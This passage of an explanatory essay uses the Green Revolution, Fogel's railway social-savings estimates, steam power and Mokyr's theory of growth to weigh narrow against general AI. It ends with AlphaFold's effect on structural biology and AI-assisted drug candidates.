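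A farmer who sowed both crops on time could harvest 5 tons of wheat in winter and 7 tons of rice in summer from the same hectare, compared with about 2.5 tons in total from the old varieties and methods. Sowing late reduced the total from 12 tons to 7. Farmers therefore wanted tractors and threshing machines to clear one crop in time to sow the next, and hundreds of village workshops began making small threshers.

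The new wheat spread first where some of these inputs already existed. Punjab and western Uttar Pradesh already had canals, improved seed and many farmers who owned their land, according to *How India's Green Revolution Really Happened*, a review in The Wire.

### Why African farmers gained later

The first new varieties were of wheat, rice and maize, while many African farmers depended on cassava, sorghum and millet. Breeders in rich countries had worked on wheat, rice and maize for decades, so the international institutes could start with good parent plants and a fair knowledge of the crops' genetics. They had much less earlier work to build on for the African staples. Gollin and colleagues date the institutes' first high-yielding millet to 1982, sorghum to 1983 and cassava to 1984, almost two decades after the first wheat and rice.

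Some modern varieties reached Africa in the 1960s and 1970s, but farmers did not adopt them. IAASTD's *Global Report*, an international assessment of agricultural science, says that some varieties lacked the taste or cooking qualities people wanted, and others suited local conditions less well than traditional varieties. The report estimates that yields rose by 132 per cent in Latin America but only 11 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. It attributes 36 per cent of the Latin American gain to improved varieties and the rest to other inputs. In sub-Saharan Africa, it attributes 130 per cent of the gain to improved varieties, which means that other inputs reduced yields and offset part of the improvement.

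Gollin and colleagues cite scattered evidence that African adoption rose as much in the 2000s as in the previous four decades combined.

### Estimating what the varieties added

Yields rose for many reasons at once, so it is hard to tell how much the new varieties contributed. *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000* (Evenson and Gollin, 2003) summarised a large study of international crop breeding. The study combined records of which varieties breeders had released and farmers had planted with a model of the world food market, then ran the model with the varieties removed. In that simulation, crop yields in developing countries in 2000 were about a fifth lower, and food prices a third to two-thirds higher. These estimates depend on assumptions about how farmers elsewhere would have responded to higher prices. The gains were uneven across crops and regions.

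Gollin, Hansen and Wingender estimated the effect from the yields themselves. International institutes released the first high-yielding varieties of different crops in different years, on a schedule that no single developing country controlled. Gollin and colleagues therefore compared crops that had new varieties with crops that did not yet have them, or never got them, in the same country and the same year. They used 16 crops with new varieties, nine minor ones without, such as quinoa and buckwheat, and data from 90 developing countries between 1945 and 2010. In simplified form, their equation is:

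ln(yield) = α × (years since the crop's first release) + (country and year) + (country and crop)

The "country and year" term accounts for whatever affected all of a country's crops in that year, such as a drought or a general spread of machinery. The "country and crop" term accounts for permanent differences, such as soil that always suited rice. The coefficient α is the extra yearly growth in a crop's yield after its first release. It was about 1.3 per cent for cereals, 0.9 per cent for root crops and 0.7 per cent for beans and other pulses. Before the releases, crops with and without new varieties had followed the same trend, which supports the comparison. The effect built up slowly because farmers adopted the seed gradually and breeders kept improving it. Relative yields were 9 per cent higher ten years after a release and 75 per cent higher after forty.

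They then worked out each country's gain from the crops it had grown in the early 1960s. For example, a country might have had half its harvest by value in a cereal with new varieties from 1965, and the other half in crops with none. By 2010 the cereal's yield would have been e^(0.013 × 45), or 1.8, times what it would otherwise have been, so the country's overall yields would have been 40 per cent higher. The actual average gain across countries was 44 per cent. This calculation assumes that farmers kept the same land under each crop, but in practice they switched towards the improved crops, which probably added to the gain.

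Finally, Gollin and colleagues compared economic growth in countries that gained a lot from the new varieties with growth in countries that gained little. They estimate that if the Green Revolution had come ten years later:

| Developing countries in 2010 | Effect of a ten-year delay |
|---|---|
| Food crop yields | 15% lower |
| Income per person | 17% lower (1,273 dollars) |
| Population | 223 million higher |
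| Total output lost, 1965–2010 | 83 trillion dollars |

The last figure is about one year of world output. Population would have been higher because, in their data, women had fewer children in countries that gained more from the new varieties, and this outweighed the fall in deaths. They estimate that income per person would have been 51 per cent lower if the Green Revolution had never happened, but they consider that scenario rather implausible because commercial or national breeders would probably have made similar advances later. Stone's history supports this view, since Indian breeders had already developed their own dwarf wheats but had not released them.

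The estimate for yields is more reliable than the one for incomes, which has a wide margin of error, from somewhat over a third of the central estimate to about one and a half times it. The countries that gained most also grew a lot of rice and wheat, and many were in Asia, where several economies began growing quickly after 1965 partly for other reasons. Similar growth before 1965 is reassuring, but those other reasons could still explain part of the difference afterwards.

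The effect on industry is disputed too. Gollin and colleagues find that higher yields moved workers out of farming, which explains part of the rise in income. *Agricultural Development and Structural Change, Within and Across Countries* (Moscona, 2019) finds the opposite across Indian districts, where higher farm productivity raised incomes but reduced manufacturing employment and the growth of towns. Both findings can be true because a district can sell its extra grain to the rest of India and specialise in farming, while a country that trades little food needs fewer farmers once each farmer grows more.

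### The revisionist case

Since 2010, several historians have argued that the new seeds did much less for India than is usually claimed. Glenn Davis Stone, an American anthropologist, brings their work together in *New Histories of the Indian Green Revolution* (2019).

Stone argues that India imported wheat because of government policy, not because its population had outgrown its farms, as the usual story holds. The government favoured heavy industry over farming and accepted surplus American grain, which kept food cheap for city workers but discouraged Indian farmers from growing more. Farmers meanwhile moved millions of acres from rice to jute, much of it for export. A two-year drought began in 1965. American newspapers reported famine in the state of Bihar, but later studies found little evidence of extra deaths. The rains returned just in time for the first big crop of dwarf wheat. Cotton,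 tea and jute also had record yields that year, and so did crops in China, where nobody had planted the new grains.

Stone also doubts that the seed was the main cause of the wheat boom. He cites the historian Kapil Subramanian, who gives most of the credit to private tube wells, and Marci Baranski, who found that Borlaug's main varieties beat tall Indian wheats only with at least 80 kilograms of fertiliser per hectare. In *The Green Revolution is a warning, not a blueprint*, published in The Conversation, Stone adds that higher government prices led farmers to plant more wheat and less of other crops. Annual growth in India's total food grain output fell from 2.8 per cent before the Green Revolution to 1.9 per cent during it, and growth in rice output fell from 3.5 to 1.9 per cent. Yields of pulses, an important source of protein, declined. Stone concludes that India probably grew no more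 food than it would have otherwise, and in a blog post, *Historians rethink the Green Revolution*, he suggests that the Green Revolution saved no lives.

Weather explains less than this account implies. Borlaug's baseline was the 1965 harvest, before the drought reduced output, and the 1970 wheat crop was still 63 per cent larger. Gollin and colleagues' method also removes the effect of good and bad years, because these affect old and new crops alike.

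A stronger objection is that government policy may explain part of the effect. If a government raises the price of wheat and subsidises wells for wheat growers just as a new wheat arrives, a comparison between crops will attribute the effect of that support to the new variety. India's price policy cannot explain a pattern across 90 countries and 16 crops with different release dates, but other governments may also have supported a crop when better seed became available. The 44 per cent is therefore best read as the combined effect of new varieties and any extra support they attracted.

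Subramanian's question of whether wells or seed caused the boom may have no single answer. When two inputs each make the other more useful, the share of the gain credited to either depends on which is added first. Dwarf wheat gave little advantage without fertiliser and water, and heavy fertiliser was largely wasted on wheat that fell over. Baranski's threshold fits this, but it conflicts with field studies cited by Gollin and colleagues, in which new varieties typically yielded at least 50 per cent more than traditional ones with the same inputs. The results may differ because the fields received different amounts of fertiliser.

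Stone's growth figures show less than they seem to. He describes India's output as rising in a straight line for half a century and also as slowing in percentage terms, but these are largely the same fact. At 2.8 per cent a year, output grows by half in 15 years, and the original yearly addition is then only about 1.9 per cent of the new total. Steady growth also doesn't prove that the new seeds added nothing, since the old sources of growth might have run out. Chip makers, for example, kept up their steady pace only by doing far more research. In India, growth in the area under rice slowed during the Green Revolution, and by Borlaug's account there was little room to expand farmland in Asia's densely populated regions, so further growth had to come mostly from higher yields.

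The slow build-up that Gollin and colleagues measured also resolves part of the dispute. If new varieties raise yields by only about 9 per cent in their first ten years, total food output would not have risen sharply in the late 1960s and 1970s, and most of the benefit would have come later. Stone has good grounds for rejecting the claim that dwarf wheat rescued India from imminent mass starvation, but his stronger claim, that the varieties added no food at all, is hard to reconcile with the evidence from other crops and countries.

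### Who gained, and the environmental costs

The early gains in India went disproportionately to wealthier farmers, who could afford wells and fertiliser. Evenson and Gollin found that consumers generally benefited because food became cheaper, but farmers benefited only where their costs fell by more than the price of their crop. A farmer on dry land who could not use the new seed still had to sell at the lower price. An economist writing for the Institute of Development Studies recalls fearing at first that the poor would gain little. By 1987 he had come to think that the Green Revolution was very good for them because it created work, eventually raised wages and greatly reduced the price of food, even though it left the class structure of rural India intact.

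Indian farmers used 8 kilograms of fertiliser per ton of food in 1965 and 44 kilograms in 1980, by Stone's figures. Fertiliser and pesticides have polluted soil and water in Punjab, and pumping has lowered the water table there. However, Gollin and colleagues estimate that higher yields let farmers cultivate less land than they otherwise would have, which spared some forest and grassland. Mantell (2003) quotes Evenson and Gollin as saying that it is "unclear what alternative scenario" could have fed the growing population with less damage to the environment. Stone answers that India had plenty of manure and rural labour, and that its planners had wanted to use more of both. No country of India's size has tested that alternative over the same decades, so the yields it would have produced are conjecture.

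## Railways and how much one technology matters

Estimates of what dwarf wheat added to India's harvests depend on what farmers would have grown without it. Economic historians faced the same problem with railways. In the early 1960s, the American economist Robert Fogel estimated how the United States of 1890 would have moved its goods without trains and what that would have cost. He concluded that the country would have been almost as rich without railways, though most historians of the time considered them the main force behind American growth in the nineteenth century.

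### Heavy traffic and small savings

The evidence that railways drove American economic growth looked strong. In 1851–52 boats carried six times as much American freight as trains, but by 1889 trains carried five times as much as boats. Chicago had overtaken St Louis because it had better rail connections. The economist W. W. Rostow argued that railways played a decisive part in the American "take-off" into lasting growth.

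Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, objected that traffic shows only which form of transport is cheaper, not by how much. He imagined a Chicago merchant who makes 9 cents' profit on a 90-cent bushel of wheat. If shipping by train saves him 2 cents a bushel, his profit rises by 22 per cent, so he and all his competitors switch from boats to trains. Yet the country saves only $3.3 million a year, in an economy that produced $12 billion.

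To measure the benefit, Fogel used what he called the social saving, the extra cost society would have borne by doing the same work with the next-best technology:

social saving = (unit cost by the next-best means − unit cost by rail) × quantity carried

The social saving from railways depends on the cost of the alternative. Suppose a country's railways carry 10 million tons a year at 2 dollars a ton, and canal transport would cost 3 dollars. The social saving is (3 − 2) × 10 million, or 10 million dollars, which is 2 per cent of a national income of 500 million dollars. If the only alternative were horse-drawn wagons at 12 dollars a ton, the same railways would save 100 million dollars, or 20 per cent of national income.

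### Fogel's estimates for 1890

The real figures follow the same pattern. Moving a ton one mile cost about 25 cents by wagon and less than a cent by train. Fogel calculated that if wagons had been the only alternative, sending the Midwest's surplus grain and livestock to the East and South would have cost about $4 billion more, a third of the national product. But all the main Midwestern markets, and most of the cities that bought from them, were on navigable water.

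Boats actually charged less per mile than trains. They also took longer routes, lost more cargo and stopped for about five months of the year when the northern waterways closed. Earlier historians had treated that winter gap as decisive. Fogel put a price on it by asking how much extra stock eastern merchants would have needed. He allowed five months' supply for the winter and one more for the slowness of boats. Half a year's supply was worth about 297 million dollars, so at 6 per cent interest it would have cost 18 million a year to finance, plus 30 million to store. His full account for long-distance farm trade was:

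| Extra yearly cost of using water | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| Difference in freight charges | −38 |
| Lost cargo | 6 |
| Moving cargo from one vessel to another | 16 |
| Larger stocks | 48 |
| Wagons to cities away from water | 20 |
| Public money spent on rivers and canals | 18 |
| **Total** | **70** |

That is about 0.6 per cent of the national product.

Fogel's 1964 book added the shorter trips between farms and the nearest big market. The railway mattered more for these trips because many farms were far from water. The economic historian Lance Davis, reviewing the book, gives Fogel's figure for them as 2.1 per cent of the national product, based largely on the value of farmland that would have gone out of use. Adding the 0.6 per cent gives 2.7 per cent, which later economists usually quote as Fogel's result. Fogel also used terrain maps to design 37 canals, totalling 5,000 miles,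 that he thought would have paid for themselves if there had been no railways. With those canals and better roads, the 2.1 per cent fell to about 1.0 per cent.

Farm goods were only part of the traffic. *Social savings* (Leunig, 2010), a review of the method, reports that Fogel roughly extended his estimate to all freight, but not passengers, and found a total of at most 4.7 per cent.

Railways also bought iron, coal and timber, and Rostow had argued that this demand launched American industry. Fogel found that these purchases explained less than 3 per cent of the change in manufacturing in the two decades before the Civil War, though the share was about 17 per cent for iron. Davis adds that, on this evidence, one could equally credit stoves with the growth of the iron industry.

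Davis understates the loss when summing up the book, saying that without railways Americans would have reached the income of 1 January 1890 by 31 March. Fogel calculated that three-month delay from a loss of 1 per cent of national income, which covered long-distance farm trade alone. At the same rate, a loss of 2.7 per cent would mean a delay of eight months and 4.7 per cent about 14 months. Both delays are short compared with the half-century Americans took to build the network.

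Fogel shared the 1993 Nobel prize in economics. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *This year's prizewinners are leading figures* (1993) states his conclusion generally, as the claim that growth came from the sum of many specific technical changes and not from a few great innovations. One case cannot prove this, though the railway was the most obvious candidate for an exception. The wagon calculation also limits the conclusion. Americans could have managed without trains because they had canals and steamboats, which were inventions too. Cheap bulk transport of some kind may well have been indispensable.

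### Why social saving was supposed to be a maximum

Fogel chose assumptions that made the railway look as valuable as possible, so that a small result would be convincing. The most important was that, without railways, people would have shipped the same goods between the same places at a higher cost. In practice, they would have shipped less and grown more food near the cities.

In the invented example, suppose shippers would send only 8 million tons at the canal price of 3 dollars, losing 8 million dollars on them. The other 2 million tons would go unshipped because sending them isn't worth the extra dollar a ton. If the average loss on these is half a dollar a ton, the total loss is 9 million dollars, not 10 million. The gap widens quickly as the price difference grows. Leunig calculates it for the case in which people spend the same total on transport whatever the price. The true benefit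 is then 69 per cent of the social saving if the new technology halves the price, but only 26 per cent if it cuts the price by nine-tenths.

Critics found reasons why the figure might instead be too low. Paul David, the historian of electric power, argued in 1969 that cheap transport lets other industries grow and that some of them become more efficient as they do. He suggested the full benefit could be ten times the social saving. David gave no examples of such industries, but Leunig offers Sears, which had a 786-page mail-order catalogue in 1897 and could hardly have served the whole country by canal boat.

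### Land values and market access

Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck used land values to study the same question. If a railway lets a farmer sell in more places, his land becomes more valuable, and since land cannot move, the benefit should show up in its price. Simply comparing counties that got a railway with counties that did not would mismeasure this benefit, because railways affected every county, including those without a line. A new line in Ohio, for example, also helps farmers in Iowa whose wheat passes through it, and it may hurt river towns that used to have the trade to themselves.

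Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, therefore measured each county's "market access". They mapped the railways, waterways and wagon routes and found the cheapest way to ship goods between every pair of counties. In simplified form:

market access of a county = sum over all other counties of (population ÷ trade cost^θ)

The exponent θ measures how sharply trade falls as it becomes more expensive. If θ were 2, doubling the cost of reaching a city would cut that city's contribution to market access by three-quarters. They compared changes in market access with changes in the price of farmland, then recalculated access for 1890 with every railway removed. Farmland would have lost 60 per cent of its value. Because land yields an income every year, they converted this into an annual loss of 3.2 per cent of the national product.

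That is only a little more than Fogel's 2.7 per cent. Much of his figure came from land he assumed farmers would abandon, while Donaldson and Hornbeck also counted land that would have stayed in use but sold its crops less profitably. They disagree with him more about canals, which they estimate would have replaced little of what the railways provided.

### Manufacturing and the 27 per cent estimate

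Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, estimated a figure ten times Fogel's. They used the American census of manufactures for 1860, 1870 and 1880, and defined a county's productivity as the value of what it made minus the cost of the materials, labour and capital it used. A county whose market access grew by one standard deviation more than average became 20 per cent more productive. The result held when they controlled for railways built in the county itself, which might have followed growth instead of causing it.

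There were more factories, but they were no better at turning inputs into goods. They also stayed roughly the same size, which is some evidence against David's idea that each producer gained by growing larger. Hornbeck and Rotemberg attribute the gain to the gap between what extra production was worth and what it cost. Manufacturers typically spent about 80 cents on inputs for each dollar of sales. In a perfectly efficient market, competitors would expand until an extra dollar of inputs produced only a dollar's worth of goods. Expansion can stop too early if manufacturers face little competition and hold back output to keep prices up, or if they cannot borrow. Anything that then leads them to produce more yields goods worth more than the extra inputs.

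Fogel's formula leaves this out. In the invented example, suppose more expensive transport leads factories to cut their inputs by 50 million dollars, and each dollar of inputs had been producing goods worth 1.20 dollars. If there is no equally good use for those workers and materials elsewhere, the country loses another 10 million dollars. The total loss is 19 million, almost twice the supposed maximum.

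The result for the whole country depends heavily on how many people would have lived there without railways. Hornbeck and Rotemberg give several possibilities for 1890:

| Fall in US population | Fall in national productivity | Fall in workers' living standards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 33% |
| 33% | 14% | 22% |
| 51% | 20% | 13% |
| 66% | 27% | None |

In the first row, everyone stays and crowds onto the land near water, where goods become expensive and wages buy less. In the last row, enough people leave or never immigrate that those who remain are as well off as they were with railways. The 5.5 per cent excludes the direct saving in transport costs. Adding Fogel's estimate of 2.7 per cent for that saving gives about 8 per cent, three times his figure.

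The 27 per cent therefore mostly measures how much larger the American economy became. Many of the missing people would have been working in Europe, so the loss to the world would have been smaller. But in the first row, where the number of workers stays the same, they are still a third worse off without railways.

These results also depend on the gap between value and cost. If there were no gap, as Fogel, and Donaldson and Hornbeck, assumed, the extra loss would be zero. If the gap existed in manufacturing but not in farming, the 27 per cent figure would fall to 16.5 per cent. Some of the measured gap could also be costs that the census missed. But modern American manufacturing shows gaps at least as large, so finding them in the nineteenth century is not surprising.

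Fogel's canals would have recovered only 12 per cent of the loss in the last row, while railways charging twice their actual rates would have recovered 67 per cent. The country could thus have done quite well with worse railways, but not with canals, the best available substitute. In the lecture *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments*, Hornbeck (2025) concluded that social saving is not a meaningful upper limit.

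### The slow start of steam

Steam engines, which drove the trains, are the other standard example of an invention that changed the world. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), Nicholas Crafts, a British economic historian, estimated how much steam added to the growth of output per worker in Britain, and found that it added very little before 1830. Steam did not match water wheels as a source of power until that year, when all the country's steam engines together made up about 1.5 per cent of its capital.

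Early steam engines burned too much coal to compete with water power where there was a good stream. For the same amount of work, an engine needed about 30 pounds of coal before Watt, 12.5 with his design, 5 with the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century and 2 by the early twentieth. High pressure required much stronger boilers, and mill owners found it worthwhile only after a better boiler appeared in the 1840s. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power.

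Crafts used Fogel's method to estimate the benefit of cheaper steam power. Between 1870 and 1910 the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from 7.9 to 4.0 pounds at constant prices. Britain had 9.66 million steam horsepower in 1910, so the yearly saving was 3.9 × 9.66 million, or nearly 38 million pounds. That was 1.84 per cent of national income, which works out to about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year over the 40 years. Railways added more because Britain invested heavily and quickly in them, but steam's total contribution at its peak was still below that of computers and telecommunications in the United States between 1974 and 1990.

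Steam had its main effect on growth about 80 years after Watt's engine, a delay twice as long as for electricity. The published version, Crafts (2004), puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt's engine. Neither version includes indirect benefits, such as the factory towns that grew up once mills no longer had to be beside rivers. Crafts thinks these benefits were also largest after 1850, so including them would make steam's early contribution look even smaller by comparison.

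### Inventions that arrive more than once

Fogel imagined that nobody ever invented the railway. For most inventions, it is more likely that somebody else would have made them a little later. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Ten years later, Charles Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France separately found the same way to extract aluminium with an electric current. Improved generators had recently made large currents affordable, so any competent chemist could try it. Kilby and Noyce also invented integrated circuits independently, a year apart.

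This reduces the inventor's credit more than the technology's. Suppose an invention is worth 100 million dollars a year and a rival is three years behind. The inventor's contribution is 300 million dollars, however long people go on using the device. The device is still worth 100 million dollars a year compared with its substitutes. People who cite great inventions to show the value of faster inventing usually give the value of the technology, but their argument depends on the inventor's contribution.

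Ogburn and Thomas's list cannot show how often more than one person makes the same invention, because it leaves out inventions that only one person made. Some of the paired inventions are also only loosely alike. And an invention can come long after it becomes possible, as the forked vaccination needle did by more than a century.

### Inventions that failed

Lists of great inventions also leave out the ones that did not work. In 1847 Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the British engineer, began running trains in Devon without locomotives. Pumping stations beside the track sucked air out of a pipe between the rails, and atmospheric pressure pushed a piston through the pipe. An arm connected the piston to the train through a slot along the top of the pipe, and a leather flap sealed the slot. The leather deteriorated, air leaked in, and the company abandoned the system after about a year.

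Brunel's railway failed, although it was as specialised as Stephenson's steam locomotives. Most other failed inventions were specialised too. If 99 in 100 inventions are narrow in function, and narrowness has no effect on success, then about 99 in 100 successful inventions will be narrow. So the fact that ammonia plants, vaccines and transistors each do one thing is weak evidence that doing one thing is an advantage. Until recently, nobody had built a machine with general ability to compare them with.

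The failures matter more for predicting how the next narrow project will turn out than for the modest claim that a narrow technology can bring a large gain, which a few successes are enough to support. The cost of finding a success includes the cost of the failed attempts, and somebody has to judge when to stop trying.

### Mokyr on why growth continued

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University, asks why inventions before about 1800 did so little for long-run growth. He received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for identifying "the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress" (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025*, 2025). Europeans had adopted the heavy plough, the windmill and the printing press centuries before 1800. Yet incomes in Britain and Sweden rose and fell from the early fourteenth century to the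 early eighteenth with hardly any lasting increase. Since the early nineteenth century, incomes there have grown by around 1.5 per cent a year.

The Nobel Prize committee's introduction, *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), describes the two kinds of knowledge that Mokyr's explanation starts from. Prescriptive knowledge is a recipe for doing something, such as a drawing of a machine. Propositional knowledge is an understanding of the regularities in nature that make the recipe work. Before the Industrial Revolution, craftsmen mostly had recipes without explanations, and nobody connected natural philosophers' explanations with those recipes. A craftsman who does not know why his method works has little idea how to improve it or where else to use it. He may also waste years on something impossible, such as a perpetual motion machine.

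From the sixteenth century on, scientists increasingly insisted on exact measurement, controlled experiments and results that others could repeat. Their work on air pressure and the vacuum helped engineers improve the steam engine, and understanding how oxygen removes carbon from molten iron helped steelmakers. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), Mokyr stresses that this knowledge also had to circulate. Encyclopaedias, scientific societies, public lectures and letters made it easier for manufacturers to find out what others already knew.

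Mokyr adds two conditions. Britain had many skilled craftsmen who could turn a design into a working machine. Without them, an idea stays on paper, as Leonardo da Vinci's helicopter did. Britain was also fairly open to change. New techniques threaten people who live by the old ones, but Parliament gave interest groups that might otherwise have blocked change a place to reach compromises.

Vaccination fits his account well. Jenner's method worked, but he didn't know why, and for more than 80 years smallpox remained the only disease with a vaccine. The next vaccines came around 1880 from Louis Pasteur, who believed that microbes caused disease and set out to weaken them in the laboratory. Steam power fits less well. Cornish mining engineers were using high-pressure steam early in the nineteenth century, before physicists had a theory of heat that explained its advantage. But Crafts notes that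 engineers put much more effort into it after 1850, once they had the theory. Mittasch's ammonia catalyst is an exception, since BASF found it by trial and error.

Robert Allen argues instead that Britain industrialised first because its wages were high and its coal was cheap, so machines that saved labour by burning coal became profitable there sooner than elsewhere. The spinning jenny, a hand-driven machine of the 1760s that spun several threads at once, owed nothing to science. Allen's account explains well why the first machines appeared in Britain, but it is less helpful on why growth continued for two centuries in countries with very different wages and fuel, which Mokyr's theory was meant to explain. However, Mokyr's theory is hard to test with numbers because nobody has a good measure of how much a society understands.

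### Single technologies and the supply of new ones

The argument for narrow AI starts from the claim that large gains have come from specific technologies. Fogel's work does not refute this, and Hornbeck and Rotemberg's suggests that one technology can matter a great deal when it lets many other activities expand. But if most single technologies are worth a few per cent of national income, two centuries of growth needed a steady supply of them. Mokyr argues that this supply depended on a broad understanding of nature, which people could apply to problems its discoverers had never considered. Applying knowledge in this way is close to what general problem-solving means, so the history does not support the idea that change comes from specific technologies rather than general problem-solving.

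This does not mean that any single inventor needed general ability. The philosophers who studied the vacuum could not have bored an engine cylinder, and few of the men who did that work could have explained the vacuum. They were specialists who could read one another's work, talk to one another and hire one another. A group of narrow AI systems might do something similar, provided that someone or something connected their work.

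Fogel's formula also makes Tegmark's claim that AGI adds little to what tool AI will deliver more precise. The social saving from AGI is the cost per unit of work with people and tool AI, minus the cost of the same results with AGI, multiplied by the amount of work. Fogel's result lends some support to Tegmark's claim, because it shows that a technology can take over an entire industry while being only slightly better than the next-best one. Hornbeck and Rotemberg's result suggests that a small direct saving may come with a large indirect one. Fogel could look up 1890 rates for boats and trains, but nobody yet knows what the work would cost with AGI or with people and tool AI.

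## AI in research: protein structures and mathematical proofs

In Mokyr's explanation, lasting growth depends on people who understand nature well enough to apply their knowledge to new problems. AI systems now do some of this work. Their best-known successes are in structural biology, the study of the shapes of biological molecules, and in mathematics. A narrow system, AlphaFold, produced the breakthrough in structural biology. Narrow systems also did well in mathematics at first, but general models contributed to most of the famous results of 2026.

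### The protein-structure problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Haemoglobin, for example, has pockets that hold oxygen. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein and blocking it.

Biologists can read the order of a protein's amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding its shape by experiment is slow. The traditional method is to grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out where the atoms are from how the rays scatter. This can take months or years, and some proteins never form a usable crystal. The American biochemist Christian Anfinsen unfolded a protein chemically and found that it refolded by itself. The order of the amino acids must therefore be enough to determine the shape, so a computer might be able to work it out.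 It cannot try every shape, because an average protein has about 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explains in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika.

AlphaFold narrows the search with two kinds of evidence. One is a set of related sequences from other species. Suppose two amino acids far apart on the chain touch in the folded protein and attract each other because they have opposite charges. If a mutation reverses one charge, the protein may work badly until another mutation reverses the other. Across thousands of species, the two positions will tend to change together, which is a clue that they are close together in the folded protein.

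The other kind of evidence is the archive of protein structures that biologists had already found by experiment. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 150,000 of them, which had taken 30 to 40 years and much expensive equipment to find. Hassabis calls this "just about enough data". Replacing them would cost about 15 billion dollars, at a common estimate of 100,000 dollars per structure.

DeepMind's researchers also built some geometry into the network. The network keeps an entry for every pair of amino acids and repeatedly checks each pair against a third, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) attributes progress in this field to more computing power, more data and better learning algorithms, which reinforced one another.

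### The CASP14 result and the public database

Since 1994 researchers have compared their prediction methods every two years in a contest called CASP. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have found but not yet published, and the entrants see only the sequences. The main score is

score = (p₁ + p₂ + p₄ + p₈) / 4

where p₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction puts within 1 ångström of the right place, p₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of a hydrogen atom.) If the four percentages are 70, 90, 98 and 100, the score is 89.5. Biologists usually consider a score of about 90 comparable to an experiment.

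At CASP14, in 2020, the second version of DeepMind's AlphaFold had a median score of 92.4. On the hardest proteins, those unlike any known structure, its median was 87. The first version had scored just under 60 on such proteins two years earlier.

In July 2021, on the day DeepMind published its full method, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, which was nearly as accurate. Baker's group had partly followed the outline that DeepMind gave at the contest, so RoseTTAFold was not a fully independent invention, as Kilby's and Noyce's integrated circuits were. But its quick arrival suggests that without DeepMind, biologists would have waited a few years for such a tool, not several decades.

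In July 2022 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute released free predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those then known. The predictions vary in quality, so biologists gained less than the number suggests. AlphaFold gives each part of a structure a confidence score. In human proteins, 58 per cent of the amino acids have scores rated confident, including 36 per cent rated very confident. Some of the rest have no fixed shape to predict. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with experimental data and found that even in the most confident regions, errors were about twice as large as in good experimental structures. About a tenth of those high-confidence predictions had errors large enough to mislead someone designing a drug.

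### How much AlphaFold has helped biologists

Biologists mostly use AlphaFold to decide which experiments to do and to interpret the results. In 2024, for example, Victoria Deneke, Andrea Pauli and colleagues in Vienna used it to look for proteins on zebrafish sperm that might bind to one another. It picked out a little-studied one, Tmem81. To test this prediction, the researchers bred male fish without the protein and found that they were almost sterile.

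The Innovation Growth Lab, a group that studies innovation policy, found in 2025 that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 per cent more new experimental structures to the public archive than others did. Their structures also differed more from known ones. The study was observational, so funding could explain some of the difference, since well-funded laboratories may both adopt new tools early and solve more structures.

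*Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI in scientific discovery, reports a much lower estimate from John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis and Baker. He estimates that AlphaFold made structural biology as a whole about 5 to 10 per cent more efficient. His figure covers the efficiency of the whole field, including work that AlphaFold does not affect, whereas the earlier one covers the output of the tool's users. Jumper's estimate is informal, but he has little reason to understate AlphaFold's effect.

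AlphaFold also had a modest effect on who works with whom. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) compares structural biologists who adopted AlphaFold with those who did not. The adopters began to work more with computer scientists, but the effect weakened between 2022 and 2024. The paper suggests that simpler software, tutorials and a web version had made computer scientists' help less necessary.

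### AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

Finding a protein's shape helps researchers design a drug, but it is only one step. They must also choose a protein that matters in the disease, find a molecule that binds to it, and show that the molecule is safe and helps patients. The process usually takes more than ten years, and about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If one year of a twelve-year project went into finding protein structures, making that work 10 per cent more efficient would save about five weeks.

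In an early attempt to use AlphaFold to find a drug, Feng Ren and colleagues at the drug company Insilico Medicine worked in 2023 from a predicted structure of CDK20, a protein linked to liver cancer which had no experimental structure. Within 30 days, after making only seven candidates, they found a molecule that binds to CDK20. But it bound weakly, and chemists normally have to improve such a molecule greatly before anyone tests it in patients.

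Companies also use other kinds of AI to choose the target protein and design the molecule. The most prominent result so far is for rentosertib, which Insilico developed using AI for both steps. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. In a phase 2 trial in China, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so a larger trial is needed to confirm the benefit.

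Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, had got further by the end of 2025, when its owner Takeda reported success in two phase 3 trials. It is debatable whether AI designed it, because its developers used physics-based software to calculate how tightly a molecule binds, with machine learning to speed up the search. Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded in 2021 to use AlphaFold to develop medicines, had not begun a clinical trial by the start of 2026.

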